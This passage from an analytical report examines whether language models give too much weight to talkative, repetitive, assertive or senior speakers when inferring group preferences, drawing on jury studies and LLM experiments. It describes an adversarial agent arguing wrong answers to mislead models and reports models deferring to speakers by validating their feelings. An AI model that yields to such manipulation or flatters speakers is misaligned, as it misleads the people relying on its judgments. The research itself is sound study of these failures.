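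Matching voices to jurors could even hide some of this silence, because research assistants relied partly on the preferences jurors stated aloud, and jurors who never stated one were presumably harder to identify. Elder and colleagues found no racial difference in how often the matching succeeded, so the problem is less likely to distort the comparison between white jurors and jurors of color.

The researchers also counted how often anyone mentioned a number that matched each juror's private preference, for all 2,442 jurors in the 407 juries. The average was five mentions, and White jurors' preferences came up nearly one more time than those of jurors of color. About 60% of juries chose the preference they had mentioned most, and about 80% came within one point of it on the scale. Frequent mention could help a number win, but juries would also repeat a number they were already settling on,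 so the 60% doesn't measure how much influence each mention had.

On average, other jurors were no less likely to bring up the preference of a juror of color than that of a white juror. But when a preference was far from the jury's median, others still discussed it if it came from a white juror, and discussed it much less if it came from a juror of color. Chloe also has an unusual preference, as the only one of the three colleagues who wants Thursday. If her colleagues don't respond to her single remark, a reader of the transcript has even less reason to notice it.

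### What the word counts still revealed

The same regressions also contain evidence for the other side. Jurors whose preferences were further from the median spoke more, by about 15% for each point of distance. The argument from costly participation predicts this, especially under a unanimity rule. But these jurors may also have spoken more because the others kept asking them to justify their numbers.

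In the plagiarism discussions, by contrast, the students who would speak most agreed more with the rest of their group, even before the discussion began, than the fifth-ranked speakers did (average correlations of 0.49 and 0.40). These groups only had to make recommendations, and they had no unanimity rule to give a lone objector power. Whether heavy talkers tend to be dissenters or typical members may therefore depend on how the group makes its decision.

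The effect of distance was also small compared with the effect of race. The race coefficient was about 4.5 times the distance coefficient (0.640/0.143), so the regression predicted equal speaking time for a juror of color and a white juror only if the juror of color was about 4.5 points further from the median.

The private preferences show how talk could mislead an observer even where it carries information. Among jurors of the same race, those who wanted heavier punishment spoke slightly more, by about 6% per point. But jurors of color wanted heavier punishment than white jurors and spoke much less. Suppose that wanting heavier punishment reflects stronger concern about the harm. An observer who took more words to mean more concern would tend to be right when comparing two white jurors, or two jurors of color, and wrong when comparing the two groups. (The supposition is shaky, since a juror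 could feel strongly that the punishment should be light.)

Together, the three measures of preference explained little of the variation in how much each juror talked. Adding them to the regression raised the share of variation explained from about 5% to 9%. Adding the foreperson's role and the length of the discussion raised it to 30%, and forepersons spoke nearly four times as much as other jurors. Longer discussions contain more words from everyone, so part of that increase doesn't reflect who dominated.

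The small contribution of preferences doesn't measure how much of the talk comes from stakes. The jurors recorded what they wanted but not how much it mattered to them, and they received $35 whatever they decided. The students in the plagiarism study were also discussing an imaginary case. When nobody has much to gain or lose, differences in stakes can't explain much of the talk, so personality and status explain more of it.

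This difference could matter a lot in the model of talk as the sum of stake, habit and chance, which gave talk a calibrated weight of 1/4. If the variance of stakes falls from 1 to 0.1, as it might in a laboratory exercise, the weight drops to 0.1/3.1, or about 0.03. If it rises to 4, as it might in a meeting about which offices a company should close, the weight becomes 4/7, or about 0.57. Habit and status are just as strong in all three cases. A researcher who had only watched mock juries could conclude that talk is almost no guide to stakes, and be badly wrong about the meeting on office closures.

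## Whether models give more weight to those who say more

In 2025, Lubos and colleagues warned that models might over-represent dominant opinions. This was only a conjecture, but they did describe how such a problem could stay hidden. If group members go along with a leader's view instead of saying what they really want, a recommender system that has only their stated preferences may infer a consensus. Lubos and colleagues suggest that one warning sign is a member who always copies a particular colleague's ratings.

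### A longer argument for the wrong answer

The closest experiment concerns questions of fact. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave a model a multiple-choice question along with the answers of five other models, and told it to combine their views into one final answer. Four of these peers tried to answer the question, and each gave a one-sentence reason. The fifth, the opponent, was told to argue for a particular wrong answer as persuasively as it could, and its reason ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs. The researchers shuffled the five responses so that their order would not favor any of them.

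Most of the questions came from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Each question presents two people and asks which one fits a description. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The other version adds facts that determine the answer. Ko and colleagues used 2,836 questions about gender identity and 3,440 about race or ethnicity. They varied the length of the argument in tests of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, and in each run the same model played all six parts.

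The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, a second opponent replaces one of the honest peers, and both opponents write one sentence.

| Questions | Model | One opponent, one sentence | One opponent, three paragraphs | Two opponents, one sentence each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ambiguous | 7B | 97.9 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| Gender, ambiguous | 14B | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
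| Gender, settled | 7B | 77.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Gender, settled | 14B | 81.4 | 71.9 | 65.1 |
| Race, ambiguous | 7B | 94.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Race, ambiguous | 14B | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Race, settled | 7B | 85.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Race, settled | 14B | 91.4 | 81.2 | 73.4 |

With the longer argument, the 7B model scored 3 to 4 points lower on every kind of question. The 14B model barely changed on the ambiguous questions but scored about 10 points lower on the unambiguous ones. The errors on unambiguous questions are the clearest in the experiment, because the text had already settled the answer and no amount of argument should have mattered.

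The loss in accuracy also grew with the number of words the opponent wrote. On the settled gender questions, the 14B opponent averaged 53 words when it wrote one sentence and 254 when it wrote three paragraphs. Its five-sentence and one-paragraph arguments were almost equally long (117 and 111 words), and the model's accuracy was nearly the same for both (77.5% and 77.2%). If the honest peers also wrote about 53 words each, the opponent's share of the words rose from 20% with one sentence to about 55% with three paragraphs, which is close to Ben's share of the meeting.

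Ko and colleagues suggest that one long-winded opponent can lower a model's performance as much as a larger number of opponents. That fits the 7B model's results on the settled questions, where extra paragraphs and a second opponent each lowered its score by about 3 points. But a second opponent lowered the 14B model's score by 16 to 18 points, clearly more than the extra paragraphs did. A model estimating what a group wants should adjust its estimate when a second person takes the same side, whereas extra words from the first person may add very little information.

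They also suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable to long misleading arguments. Their data can't establish this, because the 14B model had a harder test. Its opponent wrote about 254 words in three paragraphs, compared with about 175 for the 7B opponent, and in their other experiments 14B peers misled a model more than 7B peers did. The 14B model still lost about twice as much per extra word, but a fair comparison would require both models to read the same arguments.

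The 14B model may also lean toward answering "unknown". Without peers, it got 99% of the ambiguous gender questions right but only 83% of the settled ones. In one example from Ko and colleagues, a nervous man who has just started counseling and a woman who is an experienced therapist come to a crisis center, and the question is which of them provides counseling. The opponent argued at length that there wasn't enough information, and the model agreed, repeating the opponent's phrasing. The long argument for caution may have strengthened the model's existing tendency to answer "unknown".

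The ten-point fall comes from one model on one kind of question, and the effect was small on other kinds. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, the 7B model answered 27 fewer of 1,400 questions correctly with three paragraphs instead of one sentence, and the 14B model answered 10 fewer. On a benchmark about when to use software tools and which to choose, scores fell by about 1 to 2.5 points.

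### Length and content

A longer argument usually makes more points. The opponents were instructed to be persuasive, and some versions of the instructions allowed invented sources, so an opponent could fit more false claims into 254 words than into 53. Ko and colleagues point out that the texts in their other experiments differed in length by only a few words. This rules out length as the explanation for those results, but it doesn't show that length, rather than the additional content, explains this one.

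In their experiment on style, they told three opponents at once to stress their own credibility, to use logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. On BBQ, these styles lowered the 14B model's accuracy by up to 7 points on ambiguous questions and had no effect on settled ones, the reverse of the pattern for length. A longer text may therefore do something other than make an argument sound more persuasive, although the comparison is loose because the style experiment used three opponents and the length experiment used one.

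Both Qwen models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The only evidence on a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, concerns the number of opponents. On the settled race questions, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.3% with a single opponent and to 72% when all five peers opposed it. These results don't establish that o4-mini could also resist a single opponent who writes at length. The 14B model lost only 2 to 3 points to a single opponent who wrote briefly, but another 10 when that opponent wrote three paragraphs.

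Even a large effect on current models would leave the question about stakes open, because nobody in this experiment wanted anything.

### Who gets space in a summary

A model could also favor talkative people by giving them more space in a summary. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) examined 20 models' summaries of 2,500 real customer-service calls. Its framework, BlindSpot, checks 15 features of each summary, including how it divides space between the customer and the company's agent.

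The calculation has three steps. First, it finds each speaker's share of the turns in the call. Next, GPT-4o splits the summary into single claims and assigns each claim to a speaker, which gives each speaker's share of the summary. The last step measures the distance between the two sets of shares:

fidelity gap = ½ × the sum over speakers of |share of turns − share of claims|

This measure is called the total variation distance. It is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If a customer has 50% of the turns and 35% of the claims, the agent has the other 50% of the turns and 65% of the claims, so the distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

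The average speaker gap across the 20 models was 0.148, among the smallest of the 15 features. Its meaning depends on how the framework counts turns, which Mayilvaghanan and colleagues define as continuous utterances by one speaker. Turns in a two-person call must alternate, so each person has about half of them however long they speak. An agent who reads out a refund policy for two minutes has one turn, and so does the customer who replies "okay". The framework therefore compares summaries of these calls with a nearly even split, and an average gap of 0.148 corresponds to a summary that divides its claims roughly 65 to 35.

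The gap has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the larger share went to the agent, the customer or whoever spoke more words. Summaries that favored the agent in half the calls and the customer in the other half would have the same average gap as summaries that always favored the agent.

With three or more people, turns no longer have to split evenly. A gap of zero then means the summary covers people in proportion to how often they spoke. Suppose the three colleagues' talk shares of 60%, 30% and 10% are shares of turns. A summary could divide its claims among them in several ways.

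| Basis for dividing the claims | Ben | Ana | Chloe | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk share | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.27 |
| Private stake | 17% | 8% | 75% | 0.65 |

The summary that gives Chloe the most space, because she has the most at stake, gets the worst score. That is reasonable for the measure's original purpose, since a company that uses summaries to check how its agents behave wants the summaries to reflect the call. But anyone who applied the measure to summaries of group decisions would be assuming that people should get space in proportion to how much they talk, which is the standard in dispute.

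BlindSpot's second measure, coverage, is the percentage of a call's labels that appear at least once in the summary. Coverage of speakers averaged 98%, so the summaries almost always included both parties. A single line about Chloe's son would be enough for her to count as covered.

The paper's ranking of individual models by speaker gap is also not reliable. Claude 4 Sonnet is tied for the smallest gap in the main results, at 0.134, but has the largest in a more detailed table, at 0.24. The average for all models is similar in both places (0.17 in the detailed table).

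The disagreement is much greater for urgency, the feature closest to a stake. The average gap for urgency is 0.144 in the main results and 0.81 in the detailed table, and coverage is 93% in the former and 19% in the latter. This may be because the framework can label a claim in a summary either by judging the claim's own wording or by copying the labels of the turns it summarizes. If the two tables used different methods, the summaries drew on urgent turns but rarely sounded urgent. A summary that mentioned Chloe's son without conveying that she has to collect him would lose information in the same way.

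Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for balance between the speakers and addressed several other biases. Across nine models, the prompt reduced the average gap over all features by 0.026, from about 0.27. This average doesn't isolate the effect on speakers, and most of the models wrote longer summaries, which leave more room for every speaker.

### Reading preferences in group chats

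A model can favor a dominant speaker because it misjudges what people want, even if it ignores how much that person says. Lim, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making*, tested how well GPT-5 reads individual preferences in 47 group chats from Japan. In each chat, three to five friends chose a restaurant on LINE, a messaging app. They then had to eat there and prove it with photographs and payment records, so the choices had real consequences. The researchers compared GPT-5's answers with annotations made by hand by experts in travel behavior.

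The F1 score in the table combines the share of the model's entries that were correct with the share of correct entries that the model found. For a task with one label per person, it is the share of people to whom the model and the annotators gave the same label.

| What GPT-5 had to identify | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The members of the group | 1.00 |
| The restaurants they discussed | 1.00 |
| Who first suggested each restaurant | 0.99 |
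| The restaurant they chose | 0.95 |
| Each person's view of each restaurant | 0.82 |
| How strongly each person made suggestions | 0.67 |
| How each person responded to others' suggestions | 0.41 |
| The reasons behind each person's views | 0.38 |

The 0.82 for people's views is the most relevant figure for preferences. It looks fairly good, but it may overstate how well the model infers them. The chats covered 308 restaurants, or between six and seven per group, and people probably had nothing to say about many of them, so "neutral" would often be an easy correct answer. Lim and colleagues also give a lower average, 0.73, for the same task in their analysis of errors.

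The model did much worse when it had to interpret how people reacted to each other. It scored 0.41 at labeling a person's responses as agreeable, moderate or disagreeable, which is not much better than the 0.33 expected from random guessing. Changing the prompt made little difference on the hardest task, inferring people's reasons. Four prompting methods, including one that asked the model to review its own answers, all scored between 0.37 and 0.40.

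The model correctly identified 71% of the reasons that involved schedules, such as opening hours or a friend's other plans, but only 37% of those where a person accepted a restaurant because it suited everyone. Chloe's reason for wanting Thursday also involves a schedule, and she states it openly, so a model has a good chance of noticing it. It would have more trouble with Ana if she had said Monday was fine only to keep the peace.

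Lim and colleagues describe the model's errors as an "optimism bias". In the five chats with the lowest scores for suggestions, the model rated 46% of the weak suggestions as moderate. This error doesn't obviously help dominant speakers, since it makes timid people look more assertive and so closer to the others.

The errors about responses are more worrying. GPT-5 labelled as agreeable 96% of the responses that the annotators labelled moderate. It also rated about 10% of neutral views of restaurants as positive, but only 3.5% of positive views as neutral. Suppose Chloe answers Ben's fourth mention of Monday with "I suppose that could work". A model with this bias might count her as a supporter of Monday, which would make Ben's choice look more popular than it is. This would produce the false consensus that Lubos and colleagues warn about, even if the model gave no weight to Ben's extra words.

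Lim and colleagues did not compare these errors with how much each friend wrote, although the chats would allow it. Such a comparison would still be limited, because the models are scored against the annotators' reading of the chat, not what the friends privately wanted. If the annotators leaned toward the most talkative friend, as human listeners did with groups of ten, a model that leaned the same way would score well.

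### The test that is missing

None of these experiments compares a model's estimate of someone's stake with what that person reported in private. A direct test would make that comparison while varying how much the person says and keeping everything else about their case the same.

The researchers would start with real groups facing a choice that affects them, such as teams picking a day for a weekly meeting. Before the discussion, each member would privately rate from 0 to 10 how much the choice matters. The researchers would then insert about 150 words of neutral talk into the transcript. These remarks, such as comments about a slow video connection, would express no preference, reason or urgency.

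In one version Ben would make these remarks, and in the other Chloe would make them at the same points. Both versions would have the same length, preferences and reasons. The model would estimate everyone's stake in each version, and any consistent difference would come from who made the neutral remarks.

Swapping the speaker is better than comparing a padded transcript with the original, because padding lengthens the text and a model might overlook Chloe's one remark for that reason alone. The inserted talk should also vary in position across transcripts, because studies of parliamentary summaries have found a bias related to speaking order.

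Suppose Ben, Ana and Chloe each said 100 words in the original. Ben has 56% of the talk when the extra 150 words go to him and 22% when they go to Chloe. If the model rates his stake at 5 in the first version and 4 in the second, its estimate rises by 0.3 points for every ten percentage points added to his share of the talk.

To see whether that is too much, the researchers would use the unedited transcripts to measure how much private stakes rise with neutral talk among people who gave similar preferences and reasons. If stakes rise by only 0.1 points for every ten percentage points of neutral talk, the model overweights that talk by 0.2 points.

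Using neutral talk makes the test precise but narrow. A model might ignore comments about the video connection and still favor someone who uses 150 words to give a reason that needs only 20, which is closer to what the opponent did in Ko and colleagues' experiment. A second version of the test could stretch one speaker's reason to different lengths, with human readers checking that the longer versions add nothing new. Other readers could estimate the stakes themselves, which would show whether models do worse than people. Researchers could also reuse the transcripts to test each new model.

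The researchers should also ask which day the model would choose. If the model rates Ana's stake at 1 and Chloe's at 9, raising its rating of Ben's from 4 to 5 still leaves Thursday ahead. If it rates Chloe's at 5.5, the same increase changes its choice to Monday.

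## Whether models read repetition, assertiveness and job title as signs of stake

Ben could sway a model even if he talked no more than anyone else. He could repeat "Monday" in a few short remarks, insist that no other day will do, or appear on the attendee list as head of the department. Most experiments on these cues measure whether a model accepts a claim or is persuaded by an argument. One measures how important a model rates a statement, which is closer to stake but not the same, because a statement can be important without mattering much to the person who makes it.

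### Double counting

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to Ben having a high stake rather than a low one. Ben then says that Monday would really suit him. If people with a high stake are three times as likely to say this as people with a low one, the probability rises to 75%.

Ben says it three more times. A model that treated the four remarks as independent would multiply the ratios, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and put the probability that his stake is high at almost 99%. This would be double counting, because someone who has said a thing once is likely to say it again whatever his stake.

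The right ratio for a repeat compares how often people with high and low stakes repeat a remark once they have made it. If 60% of people with a high stake would repeat it and 50% of people with a low stake would, each repeat favors a high stake by only 1.2 to 1. The four remarks together then give 3 × 1.2³, or about 5.2 to 1, and a probability of 84%. Ben's persistence is still evidence of a high stake, as the argument from costly talk predicts, but much weaker evidence than 81 to 1.

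The method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* appears to invite this error. A language model turns what a party says into signals, such as "prefers" together with the name of an issue. The method then works out how likely each signal would be under many hypotheses about the party's preferences. For a signal that issue *x* matters, the formula is

*P*(signal | hypothesis) = weight of issue *x* / total weight of all issues

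After each round, the method multiplies each hypothesis's probability by two likelihoods, one for the party's words and one for its numerical offer. Suppose one hypothesis gives federal funding 30% of the weight and another gives it 10%. If the party calls funding important once, its words multiply the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 3. If it does so in four rounds, its words multiply the odds by 81, because the equations don't discount repeats. The prompt for extracting signals also has no instruction to merge duplicates. The paper doesn't discuss or test repetition, so the size of the error in practice is unknown.

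Any such error would also be narrower than overweighting a speaker, because the weights compare issues for a single party. Repeating a point about funding could make a party seem to care more about funding than about jobs, but it couldn't make that party seem to have more at stake than the others.

In simulated negotiations over a sports facility, adding language to the numerical offers reduced the average squared error of the preference estimates from 189 to 159. The error for one of the five parties, the mayor, rose from 112 to 159. Language therefore helped on average, even if the method counted some remarks several times, but the results don't show how much discounting repeats would have improved the estimates.

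### The same source, twice

A model that reads a whole transcript doesn't apply an explicit formula, so researchers have to look for double counting in its answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this with questions about invented people, buildings and organizations. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that each named a source but disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked which answer was right. Eleven of the models trusted government agencies and newspapers more than private individuals and social media users.

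The researchers then set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table below shows the average change in the models' preference between the two sides, compared with when the social media side had a single table from a single user.

| Support for the social media claim | People behind it | Average change (percentage points) |
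|---|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two users' identical tables appear separately | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table names two users as its source | 2 | 6.2 |

The models seem to have responded mainly to how often the text appeared rather than to how many users supported it. One user's repeated table had almost as much effect as separate tables from two users, while adding a second name to a single table made little difference.

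Giving extra weight to repetition would be a serious fault in a model that reports what a group wants. The model might give less weight to a line in the minutes such as "Ana and Ben prefer Monday" than to a chat in which Ben alone says twice that he prefers Monday. Weaver and colleagues found that people make a related mistake, judging an opinion to be more popular when one person repeats it.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the preference the models had shown without the repeat. Fine-tuning worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of a repeated social media table from 33.2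 points to 7.2, even though the training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources.

This training aims to give repeats no weight. That is right for a duplicated table, which adds no information about someone's nationality. But a repeated preference can contain a little information about stake (such as the ratio of 1.2 for each of Ben's repeats), and a model trained this way might discard it.

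The experiment also differs from a meeting. The tables were exact copies, whereas Ben would probably rephrase his point, and other people would speak between his repetitions. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and a model that could reason might notice the duplicate. Schuster and colleagues deliberately left out questions about preferences. Their results are good evidence that repetition changes what these models accept as true, but are only suggestive about anything else.

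### Repetition and importance

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) asked models about importance as well as truth. The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a claim more believable after hearing it repeatedly. The mere exposure effect is broader, because familiarity also makes a thing seem more likeable or important to them.

The researchers told each of four models to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds in turn, each with four posts. One post appeared in all five feeds and the rest appeared once. For every post, the model could comment, reshare or do nothing. It then rated the repeated post and three new statements on a scale from 1 to 7. For importance, 1 meant "very unimportant", 4 "neutral" and 7 "very important". The experiment produced 336,000 ratings of 100 statements, including "Orchids grow wild in every continent"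 and "Most American homes have a fridge".

The table shows how much higher the models rated the repeated statements than the new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.012 | +1.184 |
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.977 | +0.607 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.097 | −0.149 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.041 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) |

Repetition raised Qwen2.5-7B's importance ratings by 1.184, slightly more than the step from "neutral" to "slightly important". This was larger than the increase in its truth ratings, so repetition did more than make the model rate the statements as truer. GPT-5-nano showed no significant effect on either rating, and Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements as slightly less important. In a 2023 experiment by Griffin and colleagues, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rated repeated statements as truer but not more important. The effect of repetition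 on importance ratings therefore varies between models, and one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's.

Repetition raised importance scores most for statements that had scored low when new. According to the regression for Qwen2.5-7B at the higher of two randomness settings, a statement that first scored 2 gained about 1.4 points from repetition, while one that first scored 6 gained about 0.6. If the same pattern held for stakes, repetition would raise the model's estimate of Ben's stake, which is 2, more than its estimate of Chloe's, which is 9.

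There are reasons to doubt that it would. The posts had no named authors, so the model could not read repetition as one person's persistence. It also rated how important the statement was, not how much anyone cared about it. Chloe's remark about her son might get a low rating for general importance and still be excellent evidence of a high stake.

The study also compared statements the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen, so one appearance might have produced most of the effect. If so, Ben's second, third and fourth mentions of Monday would add little. The models could also reshare the repeated post before rating it, and Bouleimen and colleagues published a sample conversation in which the model did so twice. Endorsing a post may raise the model's later rating to match, which wouldn't apply to a model that only reads a transcript.

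### Firm and hedged wording

"It has to be Monday" and "Monday might be easier" express the same preference. The firm version is probably more common among people with a high stake, but it is also more common among people who are blunt about everything. How much it reveals about a speaker's stake depends on how that speaker usually talks.

| How the person usually talks | Speaks firmly if stake is high | Speaks firmly if stake is low | Evidence for a high stake |
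|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntly | 90% | 80% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Neither | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 |
| With many hedges | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 |

A model that applied the middle row to everyone would overweight the blunt speaker and miss most of the evidence when a tentative person spoke firmly. It would also misread hedges. A hedge from the blunt speaker halves the odds that her stake is high. A hedge from the tentative speaker lowers those odds by only about a quarter, because she hedges 70% of the time when her stake is high and 95% of the time when it is low.

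A controlled test would give a model the firm and hedged versions of the same preference and compare its estimates of stake. As with talk share, a higher estimate for the firm version wouldn't by itself prove overweighting. "Monday might be easier" suggests other days would do, so the two versions differ slightly in content as well as tone.

The experiments on repeated tables and posts kept the wording fixed, so they don't compare assertive wording with milder wording. Yang and colleagues only conjecture that models may favor assertive wording. Ko and colleagues varied the rhetorical style of misleading arguments, but they measured whether models then gave wrong answers, not the models' estimates of how much anyone cared.

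A related question is whether a model agrees with a claim more readily because someone has asserted it. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, presented the same claims in two ways. One prompt asked whether a statement was correct. The other put the statement in the mouth of "Speaker 2" and asked whether Speaker 2 was correct. Their score for deference is

change in accuracy when the claim is right − change in accuracy when the claim is wrong

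The score is positive when a model becomes more willing to agree with speakers, which raises its accuracy on right claims and lowers it on wrong ones. When a speaker made the claim, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points on right claims and fell by 18.0 on wrong ones, for a score of 33.8. GPT-4o's overall score was close to zero, but its scores varied widely by subject. It scored −53 on graduate-level science questions, where it became more skeptical of speakers, and +58 on personal disputes.

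The disputes resemble a disagreement about a meeting day more than the science questions do. They came from a Reddit forum where people post text conversations and ask whether they are overreacting. In the main test, the researchers presented a verdict on the other person as the poster's own. All four models deferred to the poster, with scores from 31 to 87, and three of them scored higher on these disputes than on any other subject.

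Yet when the other person gave a verdict on the poster, the scores fell to between −57 and −69, so the models weren't simply deferring to whoever made a claim. Rabbani and colleagues attribute the drop to the background text, which retold the dispute from the poster's side. A model that reads notes written by Ben might favor him for a similar reason, regardless of how firmly anyone spoke. But the reversal changed both who gave the verdict and whom it was about, so the test doesn't show which mattered.

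Rabbani and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini classify the explanations behind 1,910 cases in which a model wrongly switched to agreeing with a speaker. In 27% of them, the main fault was that the model validated someone's feelings or situation, with phrases such as "valid concern", instead of assessing the claim. In 10%, it accepted the claim mainly because a speaker had made it. Feelings can be reasonable evidence of stake, so some of these models may have treated real evidence of stake as evidence that the claim was correct.

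A system can also make the opposite mistake and ignore assertiveness. The negotiation method records a party's attitude only as "prefer" or "oppose". If it recorded both "it has to be Monday" and "Monday might be easier" as "prefer", the two remarks would change its estimate equally, and any evidence in the wording would be lost.

### What a job title can show

Suppose a company is deciding when to close its monthly accounts. The payroll manager will have to answer for any late salaries, so her title is evidence that she has a lot at stake. The chief executive's title shows that he has the authority to decide, but he might hardly notice which date is chosen. A senior engineer's title may show neither responsibility for the outcome nor authority over it. A model that took seniority itself as a sign of stake would probably overestimate the chief executive's stake and underestimate the payroll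 manager's.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark gives each simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10. When instructions conflict, a model loses marks if it follows the junior employee, however much that employee has at stake. In the scheduling test, all required attendees have equal weight whatever their titles. A model that does well on both tests can follow two different rules about authority, but its scores don't measure how much it thinks each person cares.

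Job titles also affect how often one LLM agent persuades another. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) assigned agents 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to persuade the other, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. In all six models tested, agents in the senior role succeeded more often, by margins ranging from 1.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B to 6.4 for Phi-3-Med.

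The researchers then described this bias to the models and asked them not to show it. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the three models whose results they report most fully.

| Model | Junior persuader | Senior persuader | Ratio | Junior, with prompt | Senior, with prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 1.30 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 1.24 | 19.4 | 23.8 | 1.23 |
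| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.13 |

Vijjini and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is the easiest of these models to control because its gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.2, but the prompt almost stopped its agents from being persuaded by anyone. Measured as a ratio, the senior role's advantage hardly changed in any of the three models, though GPT-5's second ratio is imprecise because it rests on very low success rates. A prompt that makes a model less responsive to everyone could appear to remove status bias if researchers checked only the difference in percentage points.

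Even the original gaps are hard to interpret. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-5 judge in about 80% of the cases they checked. If the judge tended to credit senior speakers, it would have exaggerated the gaps. An agent playing a teacher who gives in to the principal may also be imitating real teachers accurately. No model in this experiment read a conversation from outside and estimated what each person had at stake.

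The same study suggests that speakers' pronouns might reveal their status even when their titles are hidden from a model. When GPT-4.1 played both parts in conversations about a shared task, "we" and similar words made up 3.7% of senior speakers' words and 2.9% of junior speakers' words. Junior speakers used "I" and similar words more often. Kacewicz and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in people. A manager who says "we need Monday" could make a personal preference look like the group's, even in a transcript without an attendee list.

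On factual questions, titles seem to matter less than repetition. Schuster and colleagues gave some of their invented individuals academic titles, and most models favored those individuals only slightly. They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, which covered many kinds of source, the direct replies showed a significantly stronger preference in the same direction as the choices. In another 38, they showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. Asking a model whether seniority affects its judgment is therefore a poor substitute for changing the title and seeing whether the judgment changes.

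Rabbani and colleagues didn't test job titles, but they found that some speaker labels can affect a model's deference much more than others. They gave GPT-4o-mini questions about common misconceptions and changed only the names of the two speakers. With "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", the deference score was 28.0. Letters, gendered names and a name associated with another ethnic group changed it by between −5.2 and +2.4 points. Labelling the second speaker as a human ("User") raised it by 1.5 points, while labelling it as a machine ("LLM") lowered it by 16.2.

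The small changes may not mean much, because the main results give the same model a score of only 16.8 on this benchmark with the standard labels. This 11-point discrepancy is larger than the effect of any personal name, though smaller than the gap between "User" and "LLM". If that gap extends to meetings, a model might trust an AI delegate speaking for Chloe less than Ben speaking for himself. However, the model would be judging whether the delegate was right, and it might still estimate Chloe's stake correctly.

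A simple way to test whether job titles affect the stake a model infers is to change only the title. Researchers could call Ben "head of department" in one copy of a transcript and "analyst" in another, then ask the model for everyone's stake and, separately, who has the authority to decide. The answer about authority should change. Whether Ben's inferred stake should also change depends on how titles relate to stakes in that kind of decision.

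### Speech aimed at the notetaker

These relations between talk and stakes could shift once people know a model will process what they say. Evron and Schneier warned in 2025 that participants may adapt their speech to AI notetakers. Someone who wants a point to appear in the notes could repeat it, state it without hedging or call it critical, even if this persuades no one in the room.

A speech aimed at an AI notetaker still takes up colleagues' time. This discourages people from speaking without a strong reason, so talking remains some evidence of stake. But speakers now have another reason to talk, since their words may influence the model even if their colleagues ignore them. More people with low stakes will then find it worthwhile to speak up, and the difference in how much people with low and high stakes talk may shrink.

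The earlier model of talk can show how much this might matter. It treated talk as the sum of stake, habit and chance, with variances of 1, 2 and 1, and the calibrated weight on talk was 1/4. Let *g* be the extra talk aimed at the notetaker:

*t* = *s* + *d* + *e* + *g*

If *g* has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to the other terms, the variance of talk doubles from 4 to 8 and the calibrated weight falls to 1/8. A notetaker that kept the old weight of 1/4 would have a mean squared error of

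(9/16 × 1) + (1/16 × 2) + (1/16 × 1) + (1/16 × 4) = 1

This is the same error as ignoring talk. The notetaker would have become biased toward talkative people because the people had changed, even though the model had not. With the new weight of 1/8, the error would still be 0.875, so talk would reduce it by an eighth, compared with a quarter before.

The assumption that *g* is unrelated to stake may be too pessimistic. People who care more have more reason to get their point into the notes, and if they adapted most, their extra talk would preserve some of the evidence about stake or even add to it. But to adapt, people must also know that the notetaker is there, guess what it responds to and be willing to change how they speak to suit it. Ben may well do all of this for a stake of 2, while Chloe, who has to leave early and has said her one sentence, may not think of it.

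## Correcting by treating each speaker separately and equally

A company could try several ways to stop its AI notetaker from favoring Ben. It could instruct the model to pay equal attention to everyone, or have it write a separate record of each person's views and then combine the records. It could give each person the same total weight in the result, however much they said. It could also compare how much each person talked with how much they usually talk.

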